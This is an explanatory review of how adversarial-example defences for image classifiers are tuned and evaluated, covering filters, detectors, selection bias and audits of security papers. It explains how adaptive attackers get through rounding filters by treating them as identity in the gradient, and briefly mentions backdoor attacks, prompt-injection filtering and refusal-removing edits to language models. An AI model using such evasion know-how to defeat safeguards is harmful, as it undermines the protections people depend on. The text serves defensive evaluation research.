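# Choosing the settings of adversarial defences and reporting their cost: how evaluations should be done

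## Preprocessing defences and the choices they leave to the defender

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine learning model give a wrong answer. The best-studied examples are photographs. A classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, may correctly label a picture of a dog. An attacker can then change many pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the classifier will give the picture a different label. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls these evasion attacks because they target a trained model while it is in use.

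Researchers usually limit what the attacker may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an altered image x' as an adversarial example of the original image x if the model misclassifies x' and D(x, x') ≤ ε, where D measures the distance between two images and ε is the attacker's budget. A common choice for D is the largest change to any single pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.03 then lets the attacker raise or lower every pixel by up to 0.03. Most attacks search for a harmful change within the budget using the model's gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error. The simplest of them, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step, x' = x + ε · sign(∇L), where L is the error to increase. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and is much stronger.

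A preprocessing defence transforms or screens the input before the model sees it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, write the transforming kind as f(g(x)), where f is the original classifier and g is a filter whose output stays close to its input. The filter is meant to remove the perturbation while keeping what f needs to recognise the object. Much of the appeal is that f needs no retraining and the same filter can be placed in front of any model. Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026), in *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, still describe such filters as the standard first response for cameras and other small devices. But the defender must choose at least one setting for every filter, such as a compression quality or a window width.

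### Three simple transformations

Bit-depth reduction limits each pixel to fewer shades. To reduce a pixel value between 0 and 1 to i bits, *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) multiplies it by 2^i − 1, rounds to the nearest whole number, and divides the result by 2^i − 1. For example, an attacker might raise a pixel from 0.60 to 0.63. At 5 bits the multiplier is 31, and the products, 18.6 and 19.53, round to 19 and 20, so the perturbation passes through. At 3 bits the multiplier is 7, and the products, 4.2 and 4.41, both round to 4, so the original and attacked pixels become identical.

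| Setting | 0.60 becomes | 0.63 becomes | Perturbation left | Error added to the benign pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 19/31 ≈ 0.613 | 20/31 ≈ 0.645 | 0.032 | 0.013 |
| 3 bits | 4/7 ≈ 0.571 | 4/7 ≈ 0.571 | 0 | 0.029 |

The stronger setting removes the attack on this pixel but also pushes the benign pixel more than twice as far from its true value. It also erases real differences between pixels. Two neighbouring pixels on a faint edge, with values of 0.52 and 0.63, stay distinct at 5 bits but merge at 3.

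The coarser setting doesn't clean every pixel either. If pixel values are spread evenly over the range, a rise of 0.03 moves about 93 per cent of them across a rounding boundary at 5 bits and about 21 per cent at 3 bits. Pixels that cross at 3 bits, such as one going from 0.63 to 0.66, jump by 0.143, nearly five times the attacker's change. An attacker who knows about the rounding can exploit this. Xu and colleagues describe an image whose pixels are all 0.49 or 0.51, which looks plain grey to a person but which a 1-bit filter with its cut at 0.5 turns into whatever black-and-white picture the attacker chose.

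A median filter slides a small window across the image and replaces the central pixel with the median of the values in the window. It is suited to countering attacks that change a few pixels by a lot. For example, it replaces a pixel at 1.0 surrounded by eight near 0.2 with a value near 0.2. The defender chooses the width of the window, and a wider window erases more fine detail. A 3×3 window centred on a line one pixel wide erases it, because the line fills only three of the nine places, but a line two pixels wide fills six and survives. A 5×5 window erases the two-pixel line as well, because it fills only ten of the twenty-five places. Repeating an experiment also requires knowing how the filter handles image borders and windows without a centre. Xu and colleagues mirror the image at its border to supply the missing neighbours. In their 2×2 window, they treat the lower-right pixel as the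 central one and take the larger of the two middle values.

*Shield* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018) proposes JPEG compression as a defence and describes its steps. The encoder first separates brightness from colour and stores the colour at lower resolution, since the eye notices colour detail less. It then cuts the image into blocks of 8×8 pixels and uses the discrete cosine transform to rewrite each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from a flat tone to very fine ripples. Finally, it divides the strength of each pattern by a number from a table and rounds the result. Decoding reverses the division but can't recover what the rounding discarded. The table's numbers are generally larger for fine ripples, so rounding removes more of them. Das and colleagues argue that adversarial perturbations tend to add fine ripples, because attacks aren't designed to preserve an image's natural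 mix of coarse and fine patterns.

The quality setting scales the table of divisors. TorchJPEG, a software library that implements the usual scaling rule, computes the scale in per cent as 5000/q for a quality q below 50 and as 200 − 2q from 50 upwards. Quality 50 therefore leaves the table unchanged, quality 75 halves the divisors, and quality 20 multiplies them by 2.5. If a perturbation adds a ripple of strength 15 where the table holds a 40, the division at quality 50 gives 0.375, which rounds to zero and removes the ripple. At quality 75 the divisor is 20, so the result is 0.75, which rounds to 1, and the decoder restores the ripple at strength 20. The same would happen at each setting to a ripple of the same strength that belonged to the dog's fur.

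### How strong to make the filter

The dilemma applies to lossy compression in general. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) write in *Keep It Real* that too little distortion preserves the adversarial noise and too much destroys the content. They also contend that the type of compressor matters, not just the strength, because learned compressors that fill in realistic detail resisted their attacks better than those that do not. For the simple filters, though, strength is nearly the only thing to choose.

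Some researchers search for good settings. Das and colleagues tried JPEG qualities from 100 down to 20 in steps of ten, and median filter windows of 3 and 5 pixels. They dropped a window of 7 because accuracy became extremely poor. Mukta and colleagues list three widths of Gaussian blur (a smoothing filter), three JPEG qualities, two median windows, bit depths between 3 and 7, and two factors for shrinking and re-enlarging the image.

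Some papers take their preprocessing settings from earlier work. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017), an influential early test of such defences, used a bit depth of 3 and JPEG quality 75. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026), which compares a biologically inspired filter with older defences, uses the same two values and credits them to earlier practice. *DRIFT* (2025), another defence paper, took JPEG qualities 75 and 50 from work published in 2016. Reusing a value makes results from different papers easier to compare, but earlier use is weak evidence that the value suits a new case. The 2017 experiments used ImageNet photographs, which classifiers commonly receive at 224×224 pixels, while the retina study used a greyscale version of CIFAR-10, whose images are 32×32. One 8×8 JPEG block covers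 1/784 of the larger image and 1/16 of the smaller one.

### Transforming every input, or raising an alarm

A filter that transforms every input distorts benign inputs (those no attacker has altered) as much as attacked ones. A detector avoids this by scoring each input and raising an alarm only if the score exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, the model's answer on the original input stands.

Feature squeezing, the method of Xu and colleagues, builds a detector out of the filters described above. The model classifies the original image and the filtered one, giving a list of category probabilities for each. The score is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists, which lies between 0 and 2. If the probabilities for three categories go from (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) to (0.85, 0.10, 0.05), the score is 0.10. If they go from (0.05, 0.92, 0.03) to (0.80, 0.15, 0.05), it is 1.54, which suggests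 that filtering has undone an attack. With several filters, the detector uses the largest score. This catches more kinds of attack, but it also means that the most destructive filter determines the scores of benign images. The defender must choose the strength of each filter and the threshold above which the detector flags an image. Xu and colleagues set the threshold without using attacked images, so that no more than 5 per cent of legitimate examples exceeded it.

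The scheme works only if filtering disturbs attacked inputs more than benign ones, which may not hold. Mukta and colleagues report the reverse on EfficientNetB0, a compact classifier for small devices. Filtering often changed its prediction on benign images and almost never restored the correct prediction on attacked ones. They suggest using this difference for detection, but their rule still flags large scores. If filtering shifts the probabilities less on attacked images, the rule would flag the wrong images. However, the failure to restore the correct label does not by itself show how far the probabilities moved.

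Raising an alarm also does not determine what the system should do next. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, give the example of a self-driving car and a tampered stop sign. The car would drive through the junction if it discarded the image, but halting at every alarm would sometimes make it stop where it should not. For tasks like this, the defender needs to recover the correct label, which a detector alone does not provide.

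### Measures and data

Evaluations use four rates. Clean accuracy is the share of benign inputs that the defended model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of attacked inputs that it classifies correctly, and is meaningful only when reported with the attack and its budget. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result. The false positive rate, used for detectors, is the share of benign inputs that the detector flags.

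Suppose an undefended classifier labels 800 of 1,000 benign images correctly and adding a filter lowers this to 780, so clean accuracy falls from 80 to 78 per cent. A defender may set a limit on this fall in advance, called the clean-loss budget. Carlini and colleagues point out that where attacks are rare and errors under attack do little harm, any fall may be too much. If an attacker then perturbs all 1,000 images and the defended model labels 450 correctly, all of them among the earlier 780, robust accuracy is 45 per cent. The attack success rate is 55 per cent if every wrong answer counts, but 42 per cent if only the 780 images that the model labelled correctly before the attack are counted. It may be far lower if the attacker wanted one particular wrong label. Papers differ on these conventions. Mukta and colleagues kept only images that all three of their undefended models classified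 correctly, so those models have a clean accuracy of 100 per cent by construction.

Training data are for fitting the model, a validation set is for choosing settings, and a test set is for measuring the final result once, after every setting is fixed. Papers do not always name their datasets this way, so a reader has to check how each set was used. ImageNet's official validation set holds 50,000 labelled images, and both Das and colleagues and Räber and colleagues reported results on images from it. Xu and colleagues split their detection data in half, setting the threshold on one half, which they call training, and measuring the result on the other, which they call validation.

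### Fixed and adaptive attacks

In a fixed attack, the attacker prepares the perturbation without regard to the defence. Typically the experimenter computes attacked images against the bare classifier f, saves them, and then passes them through the filter g. An adaptive attack targets the filter and classifier together, f(g(x)). Athalye and colleagues define it as an attack that begins once the defender has specified the defence completely, in which the attacker uses full knowledge of the defence and is restricted only by the threat model, the stated assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and powers. They compare a last adaptive attack, after the final change to the defence, to evaluating a model on test data. The defender must therefore publish every setting, since nobody can attack or check a defence whose settings are missing.

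Rounding looks like an obstacle to such an attacker. A small change in the input usually leaves a rounded output where it was, so the gradient through the filter is zero or undefined. The way round it takes one line. Because g(x) is close to x, the attacker runs the real filter forwards and, when working out the gradient, treats the filter as if it had done nothing:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ₓ f(x), evaluated at the point g(x).

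Although the approximation is crude at any one step, it is good enough over many steps that Athalye and colleagues used it to bypass both bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on models for continuous control, found that JPEG and median filtering lost more of their benefit under adaptive attack than added random noise did. It suggests that this is because such filters are structured and deterministic, so an attacker can model them.

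The terms "gray-box" and "white-box" do not indicate whether an attack is fixed or adapted to the defence. Das and colleagues use "gray-box" for an attacker who knows the model's weights but is unaware of the defence. Räber and colleagues use it for an attacker who knows the defence and can run it, but cannot compute gradients through it. Mukta and colleagues use "white-box" because their attacker has full access to the model, but the attack is still fixed.

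Carlini and colleagues consider success against a fixed attack very little proof of security, because a defender cannot reasonably expect the method to stay secret. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) adds that an adaptive attack is probably badly designed if it does no better than one designed without regard to the defence. Failure against a fixed attack can still count against a defence. Mukta and colleagues used only FGSM, and they argue that a filter which fails against so weak an attack has no prospects against a better one. Success against a weak attack, however, does not imply success against a stronger one. *MissClick* (2026), which studies attacks on models that choose where to click on a screen, found that JPEG compression and blur sharply reduced the attack success rate, and it rightly limits this finding to attacks prepared without the filter in view.

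### What an evaluation has to answer

Defending against backdoor attacks and filtering text for language models involve similar choices. In a backdoor attack, someone plants hidden behaviour in a model during training, and a trigger pattern in a later input activates it. Language model filters screen text for content such as instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or email. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) applies the distinction between fixed and adaptive attacks to such defences.

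All these cases raise three questions. The first is which data the defender uses to choose the settings, whether benign inputs kept aside for the purpose, attacked inputs, or the same images that produce the final result. The second is how much a paper must show of its sweep, an experiment that repeats one evaluation over a range of settings. A reader who sees only the best row cannot tell a sound defence from a lucky setting. The third is which costs to report beside the robustness figures. Das and colleagues complained in 2018 that research on defences rarely dealt with practicality, and named two image-cleaning methods whose computing demands put real-time use in doubt. A defence's overhead is the extra time, memory and computation it adds on the same hardware. Whether anyone can deploy the defence depends on its overhead, its false alarms, and whether it needs extra data, access to the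 model's internals or retraining.

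## The statistical case for choosing settings on separate, benign data

Suppose a defender runs one filter at eight settings against the same attack and reports the highest of the eight robust accuracies. Because the defender used the same images to pick the setting and to score it, the reported figure will be too high on average, even if each measurement was sound.

### Why the best result of a sweep is too high

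If a defence's true robust accuracy is p, its measured accuracy on n test images has a standard error (its typical distance from the truth) of √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 images and a true accuracy of 50 per cent, this is √(0.25/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. A single setting could easily score 45 or 55 per cent by chance, but its measured accuracy is right on average.

Suppose all eight settings have a true robust accuracy of 50 per cent and their errors are independent. All eight scores will be at or below 50 per cent in fewer than one sweep in a hundred, so the best score will almost always exceed the true accuracy. The largest of eight draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.42 standard errors above the mean, so the best score will be about 7 points too high on average. If the defender measured that setting again on fresh images, it would score 50 per cent on average. With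 1,000 images, the standard error falls to 1.6 points and the average excess to about 2.3.

In a real sweep the errors are correlated, because the experimenter runs every setting on the same images. If the 100 images happen to be easy, all eight scores rise together. Only the images on which the settings disagree can make one setting look better than another. If each pair of settings disagrees on 10 of the 100 images, the correlation ρ between their errors is 0.8 in this example. Equal correlation between all pairs multiplies the excess by √(1 − ρ), here 0.45, so it shrinks from 7 points to about 3. The shared error may still put the reported figure several points off in either direction, but it does not favour the defender.

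| Equally good settings tried | Excess, 100 images, independent errors | Excess, 100 images, ρ = 0.8 | Excess, 1,000 images, independent errors | Excess, 1,000 images, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 points | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 7.1 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 9.3 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 11.2 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 1.6 |

The excess grows slowly with the number of settings and falls with the square root of the number of images. It also depends on how close the settings are in performance. If one is far better than the rest, it will score highest whichever images are sampled, and its score will be nearly unbiased.

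Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, measured the effect on 13 benchmark datasets. They used a classical classifier with only two hyperparameters and scored it by cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. They chose the hyperparameters either once, using all the data, or afresh for each test, without the part held out. Choosing them once gave a lower error rate on every dataset, by 0.02 to 1.19 points, and the difference was statistically significant on 11 of the 13. The largest difference was on a small breast cancer dataset, where three competing classifiers differed by only about 0.2 points when the test data were kept out of hyperparameter selection.

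A comparison can be unfair even if everyone tunes on the test data, because some methods may gain more from it than others. Cawley and Talbot found this kind of bias when they examined another common shortcut, in which researchers choose hyperparameters on the first five splits of the data and reuse the median values for all of them. The shortcut inflated the measured performance of one classifier significantly more than that of another on five of the 13 datasets. A defence with many adjustable parts could similarly gain more from tuning on test images than a plain filter does, and score higher for that reason alone.

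Even with separate data, the choice of settings can be unreliable. In a simulation by Cawley and Talbot, validation sets of 64 examples led to widely scattered choices, some of them poor, while sets of 256 led to choices much closer to the true optimum. Having more hyperparameters also made selection less reliable. A more flexible version of their classifier, with a separate scale for each input feature, could in principle perform at least as well as the simple version. On a heart disease dataset, it had a better selection score but a test error of 22.8 per cent, against 16.7 per cent for the simple version. A defender who tunes the strength of several chained filters on a small validation set runs the same risk.

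In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) use the term "biased parameter selection" for the mistake of letting the final settings depend indirectly on the test set. They note that, unlike many other leaks of test information, using a separate validation set and keeping the test data strictly isolated eliminates this one.

Attack settings can also be tested on data that played no part in choosing them. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares nine versions of an attack that changes only a few pixels, using 500 ImageNet images and two models. The winning version beat the starting version by 3.2 and 1.8 points on those images. On fresh images, the gains on the same two models were 2.3 and 2.8 points, so the average hardly changed. The gains were only 1.6, 1.5 and 0.9 points on three models that had not been used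 to choose the version. Three models are few, and they may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that a setting can suit the models used to choose it as well as the images.

### Why the selection data should be benign

A defender who tunes on attacked images has to pick an attack without knowing which attacks the system will face in use. Tuning against an attack that changes a few pixels by a lot will favour a median filter, while tuning against small changes spread over the whole image may favour coarser bit depths. Testing on fresh images with the same attack would not reveal whether the chosen settings work only against that attack.

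Defending against two kinds of attack sometimes requires opposite changes to the same setting. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) studied how training hyperparameters, such as the learning rate (which controls how far each training step moves the model), affect robustness to transfer attacks, which are prepared on a substitute model, and query attacks, which rely on repeatedly submitting inputs to the target and observing its answers. Lowering the learning rate improved robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64 per cent, while raising it improved robustness to query attacks by up to 28 per cent. Their explanation is that a high learning rate produces a smoother model, so an attacker must make a larger change to the input to alter the answer, but that transfer attacks work better on a smooth target because substitute models tend to be smooth too.

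*Dashed Line Defense* (2026) reports a similar conflict for a defence that misleads query attackers by altering the scores a model returns. Increasing the defence's step setting helped slightly against the standard attack but hurt significantly against an attacker who reversed tactics. A defender who tuned the step on the standard attack alone would have wrongly increased it.

Attackers also respond to the choice of setting. Once the defender has fixed a JPEG quality, an adaptive attacker prepares perturbations that survive compression at that quality, and the attacked images used for tuning no longer represent what the system will receive. Benign images do not change in response to the setting. A defender can therefore measure beforehand how much a setting degrades performance on them, and expect the result to hold as long as the ordinary traffic stays the same.

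Defenders can still tune against several attacks at once. Zimmer and Karame searched for training settings that balanced performance against both kinds of attack and found some with a better trade-off than adversarial training (training on attacked examples) or JPEG compression. This approach is useful when the defender can list the likely attacks, but it offers no assurance about attacks not on the list.

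### The clean-loss-budget rule

The benign-data approach can be written as a rule. Let V be a validation set of benign inputs, A(0) the accuracy of the undefended model on V, and A(s) its accuracy on V with the defence at strength s. Let β be the clean-loss budget. The defender then chooses

s* = the largest s for which A(0) − A(s) ≤ β.

Suppose the undefended model scores 80 per cent on V, and JPEG compression at qualities 90, 75, 50 and 20 lowers this to 79.8, 79.2, 78.4 and 73.5 per cent. If the defender allows a loss of at most 2 points, they choose quality 50, the strongest of these settings within that limit. They then run quality 50 once on the test set and report both clean and robust accuracy, whatever the results.

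This choice uses no attacked images, so it cannot favour a setting whose robust accuracy is high by chance. The test images must still differ from V, because an image that the model classifies easily when clean may also be easier to classify under attack. Clean accuracy measured on V has some selection bias, because a setting whose true loss is just above the budget may pass by chance, and its measured loss will then be smaller than its true loss.

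The sampling error in the measured accuracy loss is easy to estimate. Suppose that on 1,000 validation images a filter makes 30 correct answers wrong and corrects 10 wrong ones. The measured loss is 2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.6, so the true loss could plausibly be from 0.8 to 3.2 points. With 10,000 images and the same proportions, the standard error is 0.2. A defender with few images and a firm limit on accuracy loss should choose a setting whose measured loss is below that limit by some margin.

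The rule requires settings that can be ordered by strength. JPEG quality, bit depth and window width can each be ordered this way, but it is not obvious whether a 3×3 median filter is stronger than JPEG quality 50. For a combination of filters, the defender has to fix a sequence of increasingly severe combinations in advance. Even for a single filter, the rule assumes that more strength brings more robustness, and benign data cannot test that assumption. *Dashed Line Defense* reports that raising a setting called τ steadily strengthened the defence but made the scores less exact, so τ suits the rule. Another setting, the step, does not suit it, because it helped against one attacker and hurt against another. If strength brings no robustness at all, the rule will still use most of the budget. The defender learns this only from the final test and should report it, because choosing another setting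 and testing again on the same images would bring back the selection bias.

The defender must also fix the budget before the sweep. Otherwise they can choose a setting after seeing the robust accuracies and then declare its clean loss acceptable. In *Pick your Poison*, a study of backdoors planted through training data, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) set the limit at 2 percentage points and stopped any defence that took a model with 95 per cent clean accuracy below 93. They knew of no other paper on backdoor defences that stated the largest acceptable loss.

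Finally, the benign data must resemble the inputs that the system will receive. Arp and colleagues list unrepresentative samples as a separate pitfall and concede that researchers can often reduce the bias but not remove it. A filter that lowers accuracy by one point on sharp daylight photographs may lower it far more on dim pictures from a cheap camera, and the rule would then allow a setting that exceeds the accuracy budget in use. This sensitivity is common enough that *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, recommends designs whose hyperparameters depend less on the dataset.

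Benign data may be enough to choose a mechanism's settings but not to decide whether to use the mechanism. *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025) sets a detection threshold from the statistics of clean samples to prevent a serious fall in clean accuracy. The paper drops the threshold for one version of the method on the CIFAR datasets because the scores were too mixed to tell clean from attacked images, which clean samples alone could not have shown.

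### Putting simulated attacks into the choice

The obvious objection to the rule is that it chooses a security measure without looking at security. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, argue that validation should allow for attacks nobody has yet seen, and that the defender should optimise accuracy and security together. Their rule chooses the settings μ that maximise

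A(μ) + λS(μ),

where A is performance without an attack, S is performance under simulated attacks, and λ is the weight given to security.

They applied it to a linear classifier that detects malicious Android apps by adding up a weight for each feature found in an app, such as a permission or a web address. An attacker can evade the classifier by adding or removing the few features with the heaviest weights. The defence limits the weights so that the evidence is spread over many features, and its settings are the upper and lower limits. The researchers tried nine pairs of limits with five-fold cross-validation. A was the detection rate at a 1 per cent false positive rate. To measure S, they altered the malicious apps in the validation data as an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier would, and averaged the classifier's performance across increasing numbers of altered features.

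They set λ to 0.01 to avoid reducing detection unnecessarily when there is no attack. At that weight, a gain of 50 points in security offsets a loss of only half a point in ordinary detection. The security term therefore mainly affects the choice between settings with almost equal ordinary detection, which in practice is close to setting a small limit on how much ordinary detection can be lost.

An attacker with full knowledge could cut the standard detector's detection rate to 60 per cent by changing two features, but needed fifteen changes to do the same to the capped detector. The capped detector also did better against attackers with less knowledge. Demontis and colleagues also tested a commercial tool that disguises an app's code, but this test shows little about the tuning, since every classifier still detected at least 90 per cent of the disguised apps.

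Lukas and Kerschbaum also used simulated attacks, but limited how much clean accuracy the defence could lose. In their study, the defender wants to repair a model that may contain a backdoor and has a small set of trusted images. To tune the repair, the defender uses those images to plant a known backdoor, a visible patch called BadNets, in the model. Knowing the trigger, the defender can measure how often it still works after each repair. A grid search then finds the hyperparameters with the lowest attack success rate among those that reduce clean accuracy by at most 2 points. They repeated the search for each dataset, model type and amount of trusted data, then kept the values fixed across attacks.

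Their own repair method, tuned on only one of the six published attacks they tried, reduced the success rates of all six to 4 per cent or less, using trusted data amounting to 1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training set. Weight decay, an older method that they tuned in the same way, left BadNets with a success rate of 13 per cent and an attack using adversarially designed triggers with 64 per cent. Good performance against the attack used for tuning therefore did not guarantee good performance against the others, though the experiment did not establish whether different hyperparameters would have made weight decay more effective. They ran each combination of method and attack only once. Two attacks designed to defeat their own method remained effective even when it had five times as much trusted data. One, which scattered the trigger over several pieces, kept a success rate of at least 35 per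 cent. The other, which requires control of the training process, kept at least 75 per cent.

| Rule | What the defender chooses | What the defender must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-loss budget | The strongest setting within the budget | More strength brings more robustness |
| Accuracy plus weighted security | The setting with the highest A + λS | The simulated attack ranks settings much as real attacks would, and λ reflects the true stakes |
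| Self-attack within a budget | The setting within the budget that best resists the simulated attack | The simulated attack ranks settings much as real attacks would |

Running the simulated attacks on validation data avoids the bias calculated at the start, because the test inputs are not used to choose the setting. However, the setting can still fit the type of attack. If a defender tunes against PGD on one set of images and tests against PGD on another, the result is a fair estimate for that version of PGD but may be optimistic for any other attack. Both teams dealt with this by testing on attacks they had not used for tuning, and a defender who follows either rule should report results on such attacks separately.

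The reliability of the security term depends on the quality of the simulated attack. For a linear classifier with yes-or-no features, the defender can compute the worst attack exactly by sorting the weights and changing the heaviest permitted features first. No such shortcut exists for a filter in front of a deep network. The simulated attack may fail because the filter's rounding blocks its gradients, and the search would then favour the setting that blocks them best, even if a better attack would get through. If the simulation is weak, the clean-loss budget is the safer rule, because it limits a loss that the defender can actually measure. The security term adds information that benign data cannot provide when the simulation runs a strong adaptive attack afresh against every setting.

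### Reporting how much tuning took place

Readers may know that the validation and test data were separate without knowing how much searching went into the result. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) proposed that papers on language processing report the expected best validation score as a function of the number of settings tried. When they tuned two text classifiers with 50 random trials each, the simpler one did better for budgets below about ten trials and the neural network did better for larger budgets. Reporting only the final winner would have hidden this. In a random sample of 50 conference papers from 2018, 74 per cent reported at least some of the best hyperparameters, but only 10 per cent reported the number of trials and 8 per cent the range searched.

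The expected best score of n random trials can be calculated without new experiments. If F(v) is the share of existing trials that scored v or less, the chance that the best of n random trials scores v or less is F(v)ⁿ, which gives the expected best score. Suppose four random settings score 40, 44, 46 and 50 per cent. The expected best score is 45 per cent for one trial, which is the mean, and 47 per cent for two. The formula treats trials as draws from the four scores with replacement, so the same score can be picked twice.

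In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved that this makes the estimate too low on average. Averaging the better score over all six pairs of different trials removes the bias and gives 47.7. They also tested a common way of computing 95 per cent confidence intervals for the expected best, which is to resample the trials. With 50 trials in total, the intervals for the best of 20 contained the true value only about 70 per cent of the time. However, when Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) compared three estimators in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which model was better. They suggest that low variance matters too, much as Cawley and Talbot had argued about selection.

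For a filter with eight possible strengths, it is simplest to print all eight results. The curve of expected best score against number of trials is more useful for defences with so many hyperparameters that a full table would be unreadable, but it requires settings drawn at random rather than adjusted by hand. It also does not replace a separate test, because it rises even when all the settings are equally good. In the example with eight such settings and 100 images, the expected best score would climb from 50 to 57 per cent as the number of trials rose from one to eight.

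Comparisons between defences can also be unfair because a new method may have had weeks of tuning while its rivals ran at their default settings. *INSEP* (2026), which describes a defence against edits that remove a language model's refusals, reports its main results with every defence at its defaults, then adds an automated search that gives each of five defences the same number of trials. This is fairer than tuning only the new method, but Dodge and colleagues caution in *Show Your Work* that equal trials do not guarantee an equal chance. Researchers may already have narrowed the search range for a familiar method through past experience, and a single trial may take far more compute for one method than for another.

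## Audits of how published defences were evaluated

The selection bias described above arises only if researchers choose settings on their test data. Three teams have read many papers to find out how researchers evaluate security systems in practice. The papers covered malware and intrusion detectors, language models and backdoor defences. None of the teams studied image filters in particular, but the designers of these other systems face the same kinds of choices.

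### Ten pitfalls in 30 security papers

Arp and colleagues examined 30 papers that applied machine learning to security problems, published over ten years at the four leading security conferences. Two reviewers checked each paper, along with its appendices and any published code or data, for ten pitfalls. A third reviewer helped settle disagreements. Before those discussions, the reviewers' agreement was 0.832 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Every paper had at least three of the pitfalls.

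Ten per cent of the papers had biased parameter selection (tuning on the test data). One example is an intrusion detector whose designers plot detections against false alarms on the test data, then pick the alarm threshold from that curve. Real network traffic varies so much that an operator may be unable to reproduce the same balance between detections and false alarms, and the detector may then do worse than the paper reported.

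Laboratory-only evaluation was far more common, at 47 per cent. Arp and colleagues define it as testing a system solely in a laboratory setting without discussing its practical limitations. They advise researchers to analyse running time and storage under practical conditions and ideally to deploy the system, although ethics and privacy sometimes rule this out. We cannot tell how many of these papers left out running time, because a paper could also be counted for testing on too narrow a range of data.

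Another 10 per cent of the papers ignored how rare attacks are, an error Arp and colleagues call the base rate fallacy. Suppose a detector catches 99 per cent of attacks and flags 1 per cent of benign inputs. If there are 100 benign inputs for every attack, it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it catches.

Arp and colleagues also contacted 135 authors from the 30 papers. The 49 who replied had worked on 13 of them, and all agreed that their own paper might suffer from at least one pitfall. Asked about security research in general, 92 per cent agreed that laboratory-only evaluation is common, and 62 per cent thought biased parameter selection was easy to avoid. Nobody replied for the other 17 papers, whose authors may see things differently.

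Besides the separate validation set discussed above, Arp and colleagues recommend splitting off the test data early, because leaks often happen during data preparation. They also recommend adding tests on newer data when a method is designed for a well-known public dataset, because researchers already know from earlier papers what works on that dataset. For example, if a JPEG quality became customary because it did well on ImageNet, anyone who reuses it on ImageNet is indirectly using the test data to choose the setting.

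Arp and colleagues tested the intrusion detector Kitsune to show the effect of one pitfall, the lack of a simple method for comparison. Kitsune computes 115 features for each packet of network traffic and feeds them to a collection of neural networks. The test data came from a small network that the Mirai malware attacked after 74 minutes. The simple method only counted packets in a ten-second sliding window. It raised an alarm when the count fell below Q1 − 1.5 × IQR or rose above Q3 + 1.5 × IQR, where Q1 and Q3 are the first and third quartiles of the count in clean traffic and IQR is the difference between them.

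At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, packet counting detected 99.6 per cent of the malicious packets and Kitsune detected 88.2 per cent. The limits for packet counting were set entirely from benign data. The recorded attack is unusually conspicuous, so Arp and colleagues do not claim that packet counting would work outside the laboratory. But an experiment in which packet counting outperforms Kitsune does not justify Kitsune's extra computation.

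### When a paper does not describe its tuning

The 10 per cent figure for biased parameter selection is a minimum, because Arp and colleagues counted a pitfall only if the text, code or data made it clear. Of the 30 papers, they marked this pitfall as fully present in three, partly present in two and absent from nine. They could not judge the other 16, typically because the paper did not describe its hyperparameters or how the researchers had tuned them. Five of the 14 papers they could judge had the pitfall at least in part. Counting partial cases, the share in the whole sample would be between 17 per cent, if all 16 unclear papers were sound, and 70 per cent, if none were.

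The sample also limits what the count can show about the field. Arp and colleagues picked papers that used machine learning prominently and covered a wide range of security topics, rather than sampling at random. Even in a random sample of 30 papers, three cases would be compatible with a true share of about 2 to 27 per cent.

Researchers who do not mention a validation set may still have used one and left it out of the paper for lack of space, in which case the result is sound but readers cannot confirm it. An unpublished running time, however, does not help a defender who needs to know whether a filter can keep up with a camera, even if the researchers measured it.

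The way auditors treat missing information can greatly change their totals. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) read 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 that either studied the security of language models or used them for security tasks. They labelled a pitfall "likely present" when it was highly plausible but the paper held no direct evidence of it. Data leakage, which includes training a model on data later used to test it, was fully or partly present in 20 papers, or 28 per cent. Adding the 27 papers where it was likely present raises the share to 65 per cent. In a typical likely case, the test dataset was public on the web before the model's developers stopped collecting training text.

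Counting papers also cannot show how much a pitfall changes the results, so Evertz and colleagues ran experiments. When they leaked 20 per cent of the test data into the training data of models that detect software flaws, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by about 0.08 to 0.11.

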